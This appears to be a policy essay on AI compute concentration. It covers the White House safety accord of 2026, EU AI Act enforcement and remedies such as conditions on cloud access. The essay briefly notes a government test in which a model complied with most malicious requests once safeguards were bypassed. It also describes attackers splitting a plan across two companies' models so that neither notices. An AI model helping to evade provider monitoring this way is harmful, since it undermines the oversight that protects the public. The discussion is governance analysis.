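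Defenders can use a lead even if AI development doesn't slow down. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic says this access helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who gets a similar model later will find fewer of those bugs. This seems to be Anthropic's best evidence that a lead improves safety, although it applies only to dangers that somebody can fix in advance.

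Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are a good reason to worry about those models, but they don't show how best to improve them.

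Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Chan recommends considering common safety protocols and channels of communication now, while the two countries compete. An attacker can divide a plan between models from an American company and a Chinese one so that neither company sees enough to become suspicious, and an American lead of any length would not solve that problem.

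### What Washington asks of the companies

Washington has so far asked for safeguards mainly through a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

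- controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He also suggested appointing about ten people to oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

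The companies later agreed to dates. They are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have held a first board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI already use outside evaluators, so the commitment may change more at the other four companies.

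The Accord's origin supports both sides of the dispute over concentration. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had the idea around the time of a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft. Six companies agreed on a text within days, which would have been much harder with sixty. But the head of a company the rules would cover wrote the first version, and it contains no penalties. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may try to capture any authority governments gain over compute.

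Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both own large numbers of AI chips and rent them to frontier developers. The Accord imposes duties on companies that train and deploy models. It doesn't require data centre owners to check what their customers do, so Washington has not used compute to enforce it.

The federal government also reviews some frontier systems under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the framework is voluntary and the administration has not published it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. Until he does, outsiders can't judge what the review covers or whether a company has met its terms. American law can demand more than this, as in California, where a 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

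The US government's other aims can conflict with safeguards. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled with approval that the vice president had tried to move the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity". The government is also a customer, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified military networks. The National (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give in to pressure to remove protections from its technology.

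None of this proves that the United States will neglect safety. The Accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, and Anthropic's chief executive called the Accord only "a start". But the November chip rule shows that Washington can write detailed, binding conditions, so its light approach to safeguards is a choice. Because AI computing power is concentrated in the United States, that choice matters far beyond the country.

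### What the EU and Britain can demand

Other governments can regulate the models used in their countries even if the chips are elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trains or runs the model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as Kimi K2.5, as posing a systemic risk.

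Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026, the maximum fine would be $900 million. These powers are much stronger than anything in the Accord, and they cover Anthropic and OpenAI even if every chip the companies use is in Texas.

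The EU's power depends on access to its market, which limits what it can do before a model is offered there. A developer that uses a new model only inside its American offices may have no duties under the Act until it offers the model in Europe. By then, the model might already have caused harm or been stolen. The Commission also can't send inspectors into an American data centre without American cooperation. A company that dislikes the rules can delay a model's European release, though it would lose European revenue in the meantime.

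Britain's AI Security Institute cannot order companies to hand over their models for testing, and hosting more chips would not give it that power. Parliament could pass a law modelled on the EU's, which would apply to foreign developers with British customers, but Britain's market is smaller than the EU's, so a company would lose less by staying out of it.

### National and corporate concentration

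Many of the problems that people blame on American dominance would remain if the chips were spread around the world. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle moved half their chips to Europe and Asia, they would still own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. A safety team at a frontier developer would still compete with product teams for budget, an outside researcher would still need the company's permission to study an unreleased model, and the companies would still race one another.

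Moving the chips would change which governments can inspect a site, cut its power or seize its equipment. The US government would lose some control over where compute is located, but it would keep its authority over the American companies that own the chips. A European government would gain some bargaining power over those companies, but no say in how they divide their research budgets.

If the chips stayed in the United States but fifty unrelated companies owned them, one government would still have jurisdiction, so a foreign evaluator might still need its permission to test an American model. Researchers refused by one developer could try another. But a regulator would have fifty companies to inspect, and each would have less money for thorough tests and monitoring. Competition might also be fiercer. Breaking up corporate concentration would therefore give outsiders more choices but weaken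 safeguards somewhat, especially those that cost a small developer as much as a large one.

The argument that concentration makes oversight easier assumes that a few companies hold most of the computing power and that one government regulates them. The argument for an American lead assumes only that the computing power is concentrated in the United States, and competition among several American companies makes that lead harder to use for safety. Complaints about company priorities are mostly about concentration in a few companies, while complaints about Washington are mostly about concentration in one country, so a remedy for one will often not address the other.

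### Which remedy addresses which problem

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions on cloud access | Regulators don't know what rented chips are doing | Developers that own their chips; private copies of models |
| A required share of compute for safety | Companies can put products and capability first | Outsiders' access to models; foreign governments' lack of a say |
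| Public compute | Outsiders rely on companies for chips | Access to closed models; company behaviour |
| An allied compute coalition | One government has jurisdiction over most clusters | Ownership by a few companies, unless the allies buy chips themselves |

The government would make the most direct use of concentration by setting conditions on cloud access. It could require cloud companies to identify any customer that rents enough chips for a frontier training run, report the total, and ask for evidence of safety testing before the work continues. The company could also cut off a customer whose model was causing harm. The same duties would have to apply to developers' own data centres, or the rule would favour Google and Meta over Anthropic and OpenAI.

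A government could misuse this power. For example, an administration could threaten a company's supply of compute to make it remove safeguards. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal and procedural protections for this reason, and want governments to leave small-scale computing alone. Letting a court or an independent regulator decide when to cut off a developer would be safer than leaving the decision to the department that buys its models.

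Requiring companies to set aside a share of their budgets for safety would work the same way wherever the chips were, but it would have the problems of definition and waste described earlier. Public compute would give researchers independence without imposing requirements on any company. Chan argues that university researchers need a much more comprehensive federal programme for long-term work that companies have little reason to fund. Such a programme would help them study open-weight models, but they would still need a right of access to examine closed ones.

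A coalition could give more governments a say, though existing proposals aim mainly to keep the lead. CNAS wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with less powerful computing for other partners. The security measures it recommends would protect chips and models from rivals, and are separate from any duty to test models or fund safety research. CNAS recognises that even close allies worry about depending on American technology. The US government has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains and economic security. The government has also rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so its allies would probably have to push for safety conditions themselves.

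Allied governments that can provide power and permits quickly could ask for inspection rights or computing time for safety researchers in exchange, because delay is very expensive for data centre owners. A country that did this alone might lose the project to a neighbour, so the allies would need to agree on the same conditions before companies chose their sites.
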